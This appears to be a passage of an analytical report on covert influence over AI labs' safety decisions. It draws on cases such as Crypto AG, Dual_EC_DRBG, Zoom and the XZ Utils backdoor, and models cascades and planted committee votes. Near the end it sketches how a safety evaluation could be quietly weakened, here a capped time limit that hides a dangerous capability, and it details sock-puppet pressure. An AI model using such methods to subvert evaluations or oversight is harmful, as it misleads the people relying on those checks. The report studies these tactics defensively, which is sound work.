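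This is very slow when labs release new models every few months. A sponsor who cared about a particular release would gain almost nothing.

A tilt in hiring towards people who favour looser rules would also be very hard to detect, even for someone who knew every recruit's opinion. In a typical year six of the ten recruits would favour looser rules, but an evenly split pool would produce six or more about 38% of the time. After three years the expected count would be 18 out of 30, and an even pool would produce at least that many about 18% of the time. A lab that accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm and wanted an 80% chance of spotting the tilt would need to observe about 150 recruits, which would take 15 years at ten a year. In practice the lab would also have to guess at recruits' opinions, because few labs would want to keep a file on what each recruit thinks of the safety rules.

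The example treats opinions as fixed and everyone's as equally important, but recruits often adopt their colleagues' views, and one new team leader may have more influence than ten junior researchers. It also assumes that the team doesn't choose its own recruits. If members favour candidates who think as they do, so that the looser side's share of recruits is always ten points above its share of the team, that side would gain 2.5 points a year, reaching 57.5% after three years and eventually passing 60%.

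Even if the lab established that its recruits had changed, it still wouldn't know why. Higher pay and a coming share sale both attract people with different priorities, and a company that becomes known for commercial products will attract people who want to build them. Career advice also has an effect. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours has recommended that talented engineers join Anthropic, while critics in the same community argue that the company has drifted from its original focus on safety. Both sides give their advice openly, and anyone who takes it slightly changes the mix of recruits. Research funding also influences who enters the field.

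Governments can influence who works at a lab by deciding who may work in the country. Anthropic warned investors that its public advocacy on AI policy could expose employees to visa measures, and that immigration limits could constrain its technical hiring, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026). The company did not identify any visa action already taken. Using visas to punish a lab for its views would be coercion, but it would fit the definition of an influence operation only if officials hid what they were doing.

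### Departures and rival employers

Departures can change a team much faster than recruitment does. If all ten people who leave the same team of 40 in one year favour stricter rules, and the lab replaces them with five people from each side, the looser side grows from 20 to 25, or 62.5% of the team. The tilted recruitment in the basic example could never move the team that far.

People who leave a lab over safety are disproportionately likely to be those who favor stricter precautions. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher quit and warned that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* He had joined because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to The State of AI, which cites the Wall Street Journal. He gave his reason publicly, and nothing suggests that anybody induced him to go. But his departure left one fewer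 person inside Anthropic to argue his side, so a sponsor who wanted a less cautious Anthropic would have benefited without doing anything.

Rival labs regularly hire one another's safety staff. Anthropic began in 2021 with a group that had left OpenAI after a dispute with its executives. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable future systems, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic later that month to do similar research. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run preparedness, its work on the most severe risks from its models.

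A safety researcher's skills are reason enough for a company to hire them from a competitor. The move may make the competitor less careful and the new employer more careful, so its effect on the industry is unclear. No public evidence shows that a lab has hired safety staff in order to weaken a rival's safety decisions. Evidence of that purpose might be an internal message stating it, or a series of generous offers to the people blocking a particular release, followed by jobs with little to do. High pay alone would not prove it, because every lab is bidding for the same few people.

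Amodei has openly used job candidates to push rival labs towards more caution. This is the only public example of a lab using recruitment to change its rivals' safety decisions.

A lab has few ways to keep its safety staff beyond making them want to stay. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids most contracts that would stop an employee from joining a competitor. Labs would also risk legal action if they agreed not to recruit from one another's safety teams. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Google, Apple and four other technology companies over promises not to poach one another's staff, and it has since treated such agreements as possible crimes.

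## Cases where a state bent an institution's protective decisions from inside

In three cases outside AI, a state changed, or probably changed, a decision an institution made to protect other people. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, decided how strong its cipher machines would be. The US standards institute NIST decided which random-number generators were safe to use. The video-meeting company Zoom decided which meetings broke its rules against abuse.

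In the first two cases the state still wanted to read secret messages, but the messages belonged to people who relied on the institution. The state could read them more easily because the institution had chosen or approved a weak design.

### Two intelligence services buy a cipher company

Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. From 1970, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned the company. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), a Washington Post article, is based on a 96-page internal CIA history finished in 2004 and an oral history that German officials compiled in 2008. US and German officials did not dispute that the documents were authentic. Their writers were proud of the operation, though, and wrote little about the staff and customers it deceived.

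The arrangement grew out of a friendship between the company's founder, Boris Hagelin, and the American codebreaker William Friedman, who had known each other since the 1930s. Over dinner in Washington in 1951, Hagelin agreed to sell his best machines only to countries the United States approved, and older, weaker ones to everyone else. The Americans promised to make up for his lost sales, with as much as $700,000 up front. Nobody was altering the machines yet. US officials had considered asking Hagelin to let them, but Friedman was sure he would refuse.

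Electronics gave them another chance, because Hagelin's company, Crypto, was good at mechanical gears but needed outside help with circuits. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, supplied that help and designed the entire inner workings of the H-460, which Crypto released in 1967.

These machines disguise a message by mixing it with a long stream of characters that looks random. If the stream never repeats, an eavesdropper has almost nothing to use to break the code. Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, realised that a designer could build a circuit whose stream seemed never to repeat but did so at short intervals, and that the NSA's computers could exploit the repetition. Rigged designs sometimes cut the time needed to break a code from months to seconds. Crypto made secure versions for friendly governments and sold the rigged ones to the rest.

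In June 1970 the CIA and West Germany's BND agreed to buy Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, for about $5.75 million. A law firm in Liechtenstein hid the new owners behind shell companies and shares that carried no names. Only one member of the new board knew who the owners were. Through him and a few executives, the two services chose whom to hire, which designs to use and which customers to pursue. By the 1980s, roughly 40% of the foreign diplomatic messages that the NSA decoded had been encrypted on Crypto machines.

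### The engineers who noticed

The owners' hardest problem was their own technical staff. Executives often told the engineers that the designs came from Siemens, a German company that really was advising Crypto. That story didn't explain why the flaws were so easy to find, or why managers kept stopping the engineers from fixing them.

In 1977 the NSA complained that it could suddenly no longer read Syria's diplomatic traffic. Peter Frutiger, an engineer at Crypto, had been travelling to Damascus to deal with complaints about the company's machines, and had apparently repaired them without permission. Crypto's chief executive, Heinz Wagner, who knew about the CIA's role, fired him. The CIA was furious because it would have preferred to keep Frutiger quiet and on the payroll.

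A year later Wagner hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer whom NSA officials thought "too bright to remain unwitting". She and a colleague, Juerg Spoerndli, tested one of the company's machines and concluded they could break its code by comparing only 100 enciphered characters with the original text. Caflisch later designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA worried it would be unable to read messages encrypted with it. Fifty machines had left the production line with her design before executives noticed. They restored the rigged version for the rest and sold the 50 good ones to banks.

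Eventually Wagner told a few of the researchers that Crypto "was not entirely free to do what it wanted". They took him to mean that the German government imposed limits on the company, and they became quieter. The remark was true and seems to have worked better than firing people, because it let the researchers come up with a fairly respectable reason to stop asking questions.

The owners also wanted an insider the engineers would not contradict. In 1979 they recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a mathematics professor in Stockholm with a European reputation in cryptology. He thought Crypto and Siemens were interviewing him in a Munich hotel until a BND officer took him aside and told him who owned the company. He agreed on the spot. As "scientific advisor" he met American and German codebreakers every six weeks, worked out new designs with them and took the plans back to the engineers. CIA historians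 wrote that he had "a technical prominence that no one in [Crypto AG] could challenge".

Widman is the clearest known example of an agent with standing, which an influence operation on a lab would need. He knew exactly whom he served and did so mostly out of conviction, though the CIA paid him extra as he neared retirement. Most of the executives involved also acted mostly out of conviction and took nothing beyond their Crypto salaries.

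While Widman worked there, the owners adopted two rules for weakened algorithms: the usual statistical tests must not detect the weakness, and if somebody found it, it had to look like a programming or user error. In 1982 Argentina suspected that its machines had given away secrets during the Falklands War. Widman flew to Buenos Aires, blamed an outdated speech scrambler and assured the Argentines that their main Crypto product was unbreakable, and they kept buying from the company.

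### What the Swiss authorities knew

In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto salesman who knew nothing about the rigging, and held him for nine months. After his release, for which the BND secretly provided $1 million, he began talking to journalists. Several countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran started buying again almost at once. The BND feared exposure and sold its share to the CIA in 1993 for $17 million. The CIA continued the operation until 2018, when the company's remaining assets were sold.

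The newspaper reports of February 2020 prompted an inquiry by the GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services. The committee obtained a copy of the CIA history and had no doubt that it was authentic, although it found mistakes about Switzerland. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the committee's report, is in some ways more discouraging than the CIA's account because it shows how often somebody raised the alarm.

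In 1977 a former head of research and development at Crypto told the Swiss federal police, correctly, that German and American intelligence owned the company and had it build weaknesses into machines for export. The committee does not name him, but he was probably Frutiger. The police asked army communications specialists for help. In 1979 the specialists recommended obtaining a suspect machine from abroad, but they did not find one until 1982. The next year they reported that they could neither prove nor conclusively rule out tampering, although the circuit did not match its documentation. The surviving files do not show what the police did with the report.

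The police tried again in 1994, when Bühler's story was in the news, and questioned him and 20 other people connected with Crypto. Only two of them could describe tampering, and the rest had heard rumours. The police traced the company's ownership as far as a foundation in Liechtenstein, and closed the inquiry in 1995 without learning who the owner was.

The Swiss foreign intelligence service had already learned of the American and German ownership in the autumn of 1993 and wanted to use the weaknesses itself. When the police investigated, it told them it had no sign that foreign services were behind the company. At any one time, only its chief and one or two others knew the truth, and no defence minister learned it until 2019.

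The committee concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what Crypto did, because their intelligence service had been using the weaknesses with American consent since some point in the 2000s. It also found that this cooperation was legal. Swissinfo's *Switzerland closes investigation into CIA-linked encryption firm* reports that prosecutors dropped a criminal case over Crypto's export licences.

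The committee believed that Crypto had never sold weak machines to the Swiss government, which could inspect what it bought and influence the design. But this did not protect the government from every supplier. Between 2002 and 2008 the defence ministry found that another Swiss manufacturer had sold insecure equipment to federal agencies. The Swiss broadcaster SRF later identified the manufacturer as Omnisec, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020).

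### A random-number generator with a possible hidden key

Encryption software needs keys that nobody can guess, so it draws them from a random-number generator. In 2006 NIST published a standard that recommended four generators. The NSA had written one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG.

This generator works with points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical curve with a rule for adding one point to another. Multiplying a point by a whole number means adding it to itself that many times, which a computer can do quickly. But given two points *P* and *Q*, nobody knows a practical way to find the number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*.

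The standard gave two such points, *P* and *Q*, for everyone to use. The generator also keeps a secret number *s*, called its state. In each round it does two things.

1. It calculates *sQ* and uses the result to produce its output.
2. It calculates *sP* and uses the result as its next state.

An observer who sees the output still cannot work out *s*. But suppose somebody knows *d*. That person can take the point *sQ* behind the output and multiply it by *d*:

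*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

The answer is the point from which the generator gets its next state. Anyone who has that state can predict the generator's later output, including encryption keys, until the software adds fresh randomness.

To illustrate with ordinary numbers, let *Q* be 5 and *P* be 15, so that *d* is 3. If the state is 4, the output is 4 × 5 = 20 and the next state is 4 × 15 = 60. Someone who knows *d* can find the next state by multiplying the output by 3. Anyone can find *d* here by dividing 15 by 5, but on the curve only the person who chose the points is likely to know it.

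In practice the generator drops 16 bits of each output, so the attacker has to try up to 65,536 values for the missing bits and check each against the next output, which a laptop can do.

Whoever picks the points can start with one, multiply it by a secret number to get the other, and publish only the two points. These look the same as points picked honestly, so testing can't reveal whether somebody holds the secret number. Designers usually reassure people by deriving the points from something public by a method anyone can repeat, but the NSA had not done that for the points in the standard.

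Emails that NIST later released show that one of its cryptographers, John Kelsey, asked in 2004 where *Q* had come from. A contractor working on the standard replied that *Q* was essentially the public half of a random key pair. He added that the NSA had rejected a more transparent way of generating *Q* and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly. NIST published the standard despite this exchange.

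In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft gave a public warning in a short talk at a cryptography conference, showing that a person who knew *d* could predict the generator's output. They were careful not to accuse NIST or anyone else of planting the weakness. Dual_EC_DRBG stayed in the standard, but it was much slower than the alternatives, so cryptographers could tell themselves that nobody would use it.

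### What came out in 2013

RSA Security had made Dual_EC_DRBG the default random number generator in BSAFE, a software library that many other encryption products relied on, the security news site Threatpost reported. In September 2013, newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014) reports that the documents suggested the NSA deliberately sabotaged the generator and, in the agency's own words, "became the sole editor" of the standard.

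That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a secret contract that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default. RSA denied ever signing a contract with the intention of weakening its products, but did not deny receiving money. It said it had chosen the generator in 2004, when the NSA was a trusted partner in strengthening encryption, and had relied on NIST to judge the concerns that arose in 2007.

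Reuters also reported that the NSA had cited the generator's early use inside the government when it sought NIST's approval. If that is right, RSA relied on NIST's judgement, while NIST relied on the NSA's expertise and on adoption that the NSA itself had encouraged. RSA may well have acted in good faith, but a payment of that size should have made it ask why the agency cared so much about a slow generator.

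NIST reacted quickly once the story was public. In a September 2013 bulletin, it "strongly" recommended that people stop using the generator and reopened the standard for comment (NIST, 2013). It removed Dual_EC_DRBG from the draft in April 2014, citing its own evaluation and the public's lack of confidence (Techdirt, *NIST Finally Removes NSA-Compromised Crypto Algorithm From Random Number Generator Recommendations*, 2014). It published the final version without the algorithm in 2015.

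NIST also reviewed how it develops cryptographic standards. US law requires it to consult the NSA, so it could not end the relationship. In July 2014, outside experts told NIST that it needed enough expertise of its own to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

Nobody has published *d* or shown that the NSA ever used it. The case against the agency rests on the leaked documents, the unexplained points and the reported payment. Together they make a deliberate weakness very likely, but the evidence is weaker than for Crypto AG, where the intelligence services described their own work.

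### Fabricated complaints at Zoom

In December 2020, US prosecutors charged Xinjiang Jin, also known as Julien Jin, a China-based employee of an American technology company. They did not name the company, but Zoom confirmed the case concerned its former executive, according to Axios' *U.S. charges China-based Zoom employee for disrupting Tiananmen commemoration event* (2020).

Jin was Zoom's main contact with Chinese police and intelligence services. His job included handling their requests for information and their demands to end meetings. In May and June 2020, people in the United States and elsewhere were using Zoom to commemorate the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Prosecutors say Jin and others ended at least four of these meetings on the orders of Chinese officials.

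The U.S. Department of Justice's *China-Based Executive at U.S. Telecommunications Company Charged with Disrupting Video Meetings* describes the method. Jin's alleged accomplices opened email and Zoom accounts in other people's names, including those of Chinese dissidents, and used the accounts to make the meetings' hosts and participants appear to support terrorism, incite violence or distribute child pornography. One fake profile showed a masked person with a flag resembling the Islamic State's. Jin then allegedly passed complaints about the meetings to executives in the United States as evidence that the meetings broke Zoom's terms of service, and asked a senior employee there to close the meetings and suspend the hosts.

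If the charges are true, this was an influence operation, because Chinese officials hid their part in the complaints and used deception to get a decision from the company. The American executives would not have had to sympathise with the Chinese government to enforce a rule against child abuse or terrorism, and they had a reason to act fast.

However, Zoom acknowledged in June 2020 that the Chinese government had told it about the commemorations and demanded that it act, and it restored the accounts it had closed. Human Rights Watch argued in *How Zoom Violated its Own Terms of Service* (2020) that the company had given in to Beijing to keep access to the Chinese market. Open commercial pressure and secret deception could both have influenced Zoom's decision. It is hard to know whether the fabricated complaints changed the executives' minds or gave them a more comfortable reason to do what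 they were already inclined to do.

In April 2023 prosecutors expanded the case to ten defendants, including six officers of China's Ministry of Public Security and two officials of its internet regulator. They now traced the efforts back to 2018, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Eight Chinese Government Officials Charged*. In one episode, after the regulator asked Zoom to end a New York dissident's meetings, Jin allegedly had them moved to a server known for delays, which would have seemed to the dissident like a bad connection.

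No court has tested these allegations. Prosecutors believe all ten defendants live in China. OpenSanctions, a database of sanctioned and wanted people, still listed Jin as wanted by the FBI in December 2025, and no arrest or trial has become public since.

### Comparing the three cases

| | Crypto AG | Dual_EC_DRBG | Zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knew | The owners, a few executives and Widman, and some foreign services | Apparently the NSA; others knew only that a hidden key was possible | Allegedly Jin and Chinese officials; US managers knew that Beijing objected to the meetings |
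| Form of pressure | Secret ownership, supplied designs and a trusted expert | Technical authority, control of the drafting and a reported payment | Official demands and fabricated evidence of abuse |
| How long it lasted | Rigged designs from 1967; CIA ownership until 2018 | In the standard from 2006; NIST advised against it in 2013 | Allegedly from 2018 to 2020 |
| How it came out | Leaked CIA and BND histories, after decades of suspicion | Snowden's documents, six years after a public warning | The hosts' complaints, then a criminal investigation |

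How long each operation lasted seems to depend mostly on whether the people harmed could see that something was wrong. A dissident whose meeting disappears knows at once and can tell a newspaper, while a government with a rigged cipher machine sees its messages sent and received normally.

People at both Crypto and NIST noticed the problem early. At Crypto, 43 years passed between the report to the Swiss police and the publication of the CIA history. Some people had suspicions during that time, but only those who wanted the operation to continue had proof. By contrast, anyone could check the mathematics behind the 2007 warning about Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST still acted only after a leak, probably because a possible weakness is easier to tolerate than a known one.

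The three cases don't show how common such operations are, because they became known only through leaked documents or victims' complaints. A trusted volunteer can also introduce a weakness, as happened with the software tool XZ Utils in 2024, though nobody has publicly established who was responsible.

### How far the comparison applies to AI labs

A weak cipher gives a spy agency an unusually large benefit for the effort involved. Someone has to approve the design only once, and then it works for years without further persuasion. Only those who hold the key or know how to break the code benefit. The agency can also tell whether the weakness is working, as the NSA could when Syria's messages became unreadable.

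A decision to release an AI model gives a sponsor none of these advantages. Many people argue about the decision, and some of them will be looking for mistakes. The lab has to decide again for the next model, often within months, so the sponsor would soon have to repeat the effort. The sponsor would also have no secret number that let it alone benefit from a premature release, because competitors, criminals and ordinary users would all get the same model. Outsiders would begin testing that model on the first day.

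A hidden buyer also could not repeat the purchase of Crypto with OpenAI or Anthropic. Crypto had more than 180 employees and cost less than $6 million. Control of either lab would cost far more, and investors and regulators would want to know who was paying.

The comparison works better for the technical choices that come before a release decision. Suppose a lab tests whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, and the test's designer stops every attempt after an hour. A model that needs five hours will look safe. Executives may debate the score without asking about the time limit, and the team may keep the same limit for the next model to keep results comparable. If anyone objected, the designer could say that longer tests cost too much, which may be true. The time limit would then satisfy the rule at Crypto that a weakness should pass for an ordinary mistake.

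This example is hypothetical. A colleague who doubted the time limit could check it by running the test for five hours, but nobody could settle the doubt about *P* and *Q* in Dual_EC_DRBG that way. A bad test is therefore much easier to expose than a hidden key, provided somebody has the time and permission to rerun it.

Someone like Widman would also have a harder time at a frontier lab. Crypto's researchers worked in a small company whose customers expected secrecy, and they had few outsiders to consult. AI researchers change employers often and know their counterparts at other labs, and several criticised their companies in public in 2026. But much of a lab's safety testing is confidential, and a team of five or six may defer to one person who understands an unusual specialty.

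The Zoom case is the closest to a lab's situation because it involved separate decisions, each made quickly on the evidence at hand. Safety rules require a company to act when it receives a credible report of danger. A sponsor could therefore delay a rival's model by sending false reports of misuse, but to get a model released early it would have to suppress true ones. A lab can check many reports against its own logs, but this would be harder if the person passing them on was also responsible for checking them, as Jin allegedly was.

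Labs can also correct a bad decision, but the correction may come too late. Zoom restored the hosts' accounts only after the anniversary they had meant to mark. A lab that wrongly delays a model can still release it some weeks later, but it cannot recall weights it wrongly published, because other people will have copies.

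## How invented agreement can sway a group's decision

In the Zoom case, Chinese officials allegedly invented evidence. People who want to influence a decision can also invent agreement, making anyone who hesitates seem to be holding up everyone else. The best-documented example involves XZ Utils, a free file-compression program included in most versions of the Linux operating system.

### The handover of XZ Utils

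Lasse Collin designed the xz file format, with some help, between 2005 and 2008. He was still maintaining the software without pay in October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent a small, harmless improvement to the project's mailing list. In *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Cox (2024) reconstructs what happened next from public emails and code records.

On April 22, 2022, a "Jigar Kumar" complained that contributions like Jia Tan's sat on the mailing list for years, though Collin had already accepted four of Jia Tan's. In May a "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of the software. Collin apologised for his slowness, admitted that he couldn't keep up, and said Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future.

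The emails then became harsher. Kumar wrote in June that there would be no progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens said he was sorry but that "the community desires more", and suggested that Collin give part of the work to someone else. On June 29 Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

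By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and published a first release in March 2023. In February 2024 Jia Tan hid a backdoor in files that looked like test data and released it in version 5.6.0. On some Linux systems, the backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on a computer without logging in.

A month later, on March 25, someone using the name "Hans Jansen" asked Debian, a widely used version of Linux, to adopt the latest release, and several other unknown addresses supported him. Debian did so two days later. On March 28 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who had been investigating slow logins, privately warned Debian about the backdoor, and Debian withdrew the release the same day. Freund warned the public the next day. The backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, but not the stable versions that most servers run.

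Jia Tan's identity is still unknown, though O'Reilly's *Attacking Supply Chains at the Source* considers it likely that a group shared the name. The evidence that Kumar and Ens were invented is circumstantial. Schneier's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) notes that neither had posted on the list before, and Cox reports that many of the addresses never appeared anywhere else online, even in stolen data. *Closing the Chain* (2025) therefore calls them only "suspected sock puppet accounts", meaning false identities that one person or group uses to look like several people.

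Cox believes the pressure worked, and it probably did help. But Collin had mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan on May 19, before the harshest emails, and Jia Tan was doing real work that he badly needed, so the emails may only have hurried him. Collin could check Kumar's complaint about neglected contributions against his own records, but he couldn't check what "the community" wanted. He already believed he was doing too little, so he had little reason to doubt strangers who said the same.

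The people who built trust in Jia Tan also left few signs for others to notice. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) found that a contributor like Jia Tan is hard to tell from an enthusiastic honest one, even in retrospect.

### Anonymous letters and slow committees

The FBI deceived American political groups on a much larger scale. From 1956 to 1971 it ran COINTELPRO, a series of secret programmes against targets including the Communist Party, the Ku Klux Klan, civil rights organisations and student protesters. *COINTELPRO* (1976), a staff study by the Senate's Church Committee, found that the FBI had approved 2,370 separate actions, more than half of them against the Communist Party.

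Members of a political group often can't verify what they hear about one another, and the FBI exploited this. It sent them anonymous letters and articles, some of which it had written. It invented organisations and had informants raise divisive subjects at meetings. It also falsely labelled people as police informants, a tactic known as putting a "snitch jacket" on them. In January 1969, when Bobby Seale was purging the Black Panther Party and expelling informants, FBI headquarters told field offices to use the purge to spread suspicion about the party's senior officials.

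FBI officials disagreed about how well this worked. The head of the COINTELPRO unit doubted that the bureau could have dealt with the Klan as well or as quickly by other means. George Moore, whose section ran the programmes against both the Klan and Black nationalists, agreed about the Klan but was much less sure about the other programme. "It is not easy to measure effectiveness," he said.

These officials were judging their own work, and the FBI usually exploited existing quarrels. Communists were already arguing about the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's denunciation of Stalin when the FBI tried to widen the dispute. The committee's staff also examined the FBI's part in the split between the Panther leaders Huey Newton and Eldridge Cleaver, who had real differences over strategy. In such cases, the effect of a forged letter is hard to separate from what the members would have done anyway.

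Some of the harm was easier to identify. FBI offices reported at least four assaults as "results" of their actions. When the committee asked Moore whether it was luck or planning that no one had died after the bureau labelled them an informant, he said "it just happened that way".

The FBI mostly wanted to weaken these groups and cared little which decisions they made. A state could paralyse a lab in the same way without winning any argument about safety.

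During the Second World War, the Office of Strategic Services, an American intelligence agency, wrote the *Simple Sabotage Field Manual* (1944) for ordinary citizens in enemy and occupied countries. Most of it concerns machinery, fires and tyres, but one short passage covers how to obstruct an organisation from inside through its meetings. It recommends making long speeches, raising irrelevant issues, haggling over wording and reopening settled decisions. It also recommends sending questions to committees of at least five people and tells saboteurs to "Advocate 'caution.'"

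Office workers still share this passage as a joke because it describes so many ordinary meetings. That also makes it useless for identifying saboteurs, since reopening a release decision after seeing a worrying result is part of a safety researcher's job.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the advice on meetings had any effect. The CIA's *The Art of Simple Sabotage* (2019) says the wartime agency spread selected parts of the manual through pamphlets, radio broadcasts and personal contact, but gives no estimate of the results.

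The manual's less famous advice on motivation is closer to the XZ case. The Office of Strategic Services worried that a lone saboteur would lose heart unless he felt he belonged to "a large, though unseen, group". It proposed spreading success stories and estimates of how many people were taking part. Some of those people certainly existed, but a listener at home could not count them.

### How early opinions can settle the rest

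Copying other people is often sensible, because they may know something. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch used a simple model to show how this can lead a whole group to the wrong answer. A run of people copying earlier choices and disregarding what they themselves know is now usually called an information cascade.

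To apply their model to a lab, suppose staff take turns saying whether a new AI system is ready for release. At the start, "ready" and "not ready" are equally likely to be right. Each person has run a private test that gives the right answer 70% of the time. Everyone hears the earlier opinions, but not the test results behind them.

The first person gives the opinion her test supports, so the second person can work out her result. If his own test agrees with hers, he gives the same opinion. If it disagrees, the two results cancel out, and he tosses a coin to choose.

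Suppose the first two people both say "ready", but the third person's test finds a problem. She knows the first test was favourable. The second probably was too, although that person may have tossed a coin. If the system really is ready, someone in the second position who has just heard "ready" will repeat it 85% of the time, because his test is favourable in 70% of cases and he says "ready" in half of the remaining 30%. If it is not ready, he will still say so 65% of the time. The third person can therefore calculate the odds that the system is ready:

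(0.70 / 0.30) × (0.85 / 0.65) × (0.30 / 0.70) ≈ 1.31

The three factors represent the first opinion, the second opinion and her own test. Odds of 1.31 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 57%, so she says "ready" despite her result. The fourth person knows she would have said it whatever her test showed, so he learns nothing from her and is in the same position she was, as is everyone after him.

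Without any interference, the first two people start a correct cascade 59.5% of the time and a wrong one 19.5% of the time. In the remaining 21% they disagree, and the next person starts over. In the long run, the group ends in a correct cascade about 75% of the time (59.5 out of every 79). One person alone would be right 70% of the time, so even hundreds of further tests add only about 5 percentage points.

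A sponsor who arranges the first two endorsements, and gets the others to take them as genuine, decides the outcome regardless of the truth. The third person follows them even if her test shows a problem, and so does everyone after her. One planted endorsement of the wrong answer is nearly as damaging. The group can then recover only if the second person's test contradicts the endorsement and a coin toss breaks the tie in favor of his test, which happens 35% of the time. After that, the group has its usual 75% chance of being right, so overall it reaches the right answer only about 26% of the time.

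Bikhchandani and colleagues also showed that if the person with the most reliable information decides first, everyone else copies that decision. A sponsor with an agent as respected as Widman was at Crypto might not need to invent any supporters.

But cascades break easily because they depend on so little information. One contrary public result, even if no more reliable than a single person's test, is enough to make the next person rely on her own evidence again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much this helps when private tests are right 75% of the time. With no public results, the thousandth person was in a correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one public result during the run raised this to 86%, and ten raised it to 98%.

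Cascades also occur among real people. Neill describes experiments, published by Anderson and Holt in 1997, in which people took turns guessing which urn a ball had come from. They often followed earlier guesses against their own evidence, even though they had no stake in one another's success.

### Planted votes on a committee

If nine committee members judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 90.1% of the time, because five or more of them are rarely wrong at once.

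Now suppose two members always vote for the wrong option. At least five of the other seven must be right for the committee to choose correctly, and the probability of that is

21 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3² + 7 × 0.7⁶ × 0.3 + 0.7⁷ ≈ 64.7%

The first term is the chance that exactly five are right, which can happen in 21 ways, and the others are the chances of six and seven. The committee is now less reliable than any one of its honest members alone. If the two seats had been empty, the remaining seven would have been right 87.4% of the time, so most of the damage comes from the false votes rather than the loss of two good judges.

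The order and visibility of votes matter even more. The table shows the chance of a correct decision when the same nine people vote independently and when they speak in turn, as in the cascade model. Planted members always back the wrong option, and they go first when people speak in turn.

| Planted members | Independent votes | Speaking in turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 75.3% |
| One | 80.6% | 26.3% |
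| Two | 64.7% | 0% |

The committee does about 15 percentage points worse when members speak in turn, even if no one interferes. Speaking in turn also lets two people decide for all nine. If members write down their first votes in secret, they avoid this particular problem.

A larger committee is also harder to swing with a few votes. On a committee of 25 independent voters, two planted votes reduce the chance of a correct decision only from 98.3% to 94.5%. But size can also waste time, which is why the wartime manual recommended making committees as large as possible.

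These figures assume that the honest members make mistakes independently. If all nine vote according to one test report that is right 70% of the time, they will be unanimous but right only 70% of the time. A sponsor who could influence the report could sway the vote without having anyone on the committee.

The calculation also overstates how effective planted members would be, because in it nobody notices that they are always wrong. Real planted members would have to vote sensibly most of the time to keep the group's trust, and vote falsely only on the decisions that mattered to their sponsor.

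### A committed minority

In both calculations the question has a right answer, but for conventions, such as what to call something, the best choice may be whatever other people choose. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how many determined people it takes to change a convention.

Researchers recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Everyone in a group saw a picture of the same face. In each round the computer paired people at random, and both partners typed a name for the person in the picture. Each partner gained ten cents if the names matched and lost ten cents if they didn't. After enough rounds, all but at most one or two people in the group were using the same name.

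Hidden confederates of the researchers then began using a different name and never switched back. The other participants couldn't tell who their partner was in any round, or how many people were using the new name. Centola and colleagues describe these conditions in the paper's supplement.

In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the population, an average of only 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25% or more, most people switched. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In one comparison, adding a single confederate was enough to change the outcome.

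Centola and colleagues warn that the threshold is not always 25%. In their computer model, it rises to 40% if people remember their last 100 encounters and falls below 10% if people like the new convention twice as much as the old one. A committed minority can win even when people like the old convention twice as much as the new one.

The participants also had no reason to care about the name itself. They lost money by holding out, and they never discussed the choice. A researcher who thinks a model could help someone build a weapon has much better reasons to resist than a participant naming a stranger's face. In addition, 25% of a 40-person safety team would be ten people, all of whom would have to keep the same secret.

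The experiment is more relevant to team habits, such as whether people come to expect a written answer to every safety objection or to regard unanswered objections as normal. Each person has some reason to do what the others do. A determined minority could change such a habit without winning an argument about any particular model, though the experiment gives no reliable estimate of how large that minority would need to be.

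### What colleagues can check

Kumar and Ens, the apparent fake personas in the XZ Utils case, needed little more than email addresses. At a lab, someone needs a company account to post in an internal channel, and people would soon ask about a colleague nobody had met. A sponsor would have to recruit real employees, steal their accounts, or get the lab to hire someone under a false identity. Fake accounts in public debate face fewer checks, but they have no vote in the lab's decisions.

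Colleagues also give reasons for their opinions. In the cascade model, people hear "ready" without learning why, but a researcher can ask the first two supporters to describe their tests. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that if everyone shares their results, enough contrary evidence will change the group's mind. A planted supporter would have to invent a plausible result as well as an opinion.

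Staff can also rerun a doubtful evaluation, and a single published result may be enough to end a cascade. This works better for a specific claim about a test than for a claim about what "most of the team" thinks, which is the kind Collin could not check.

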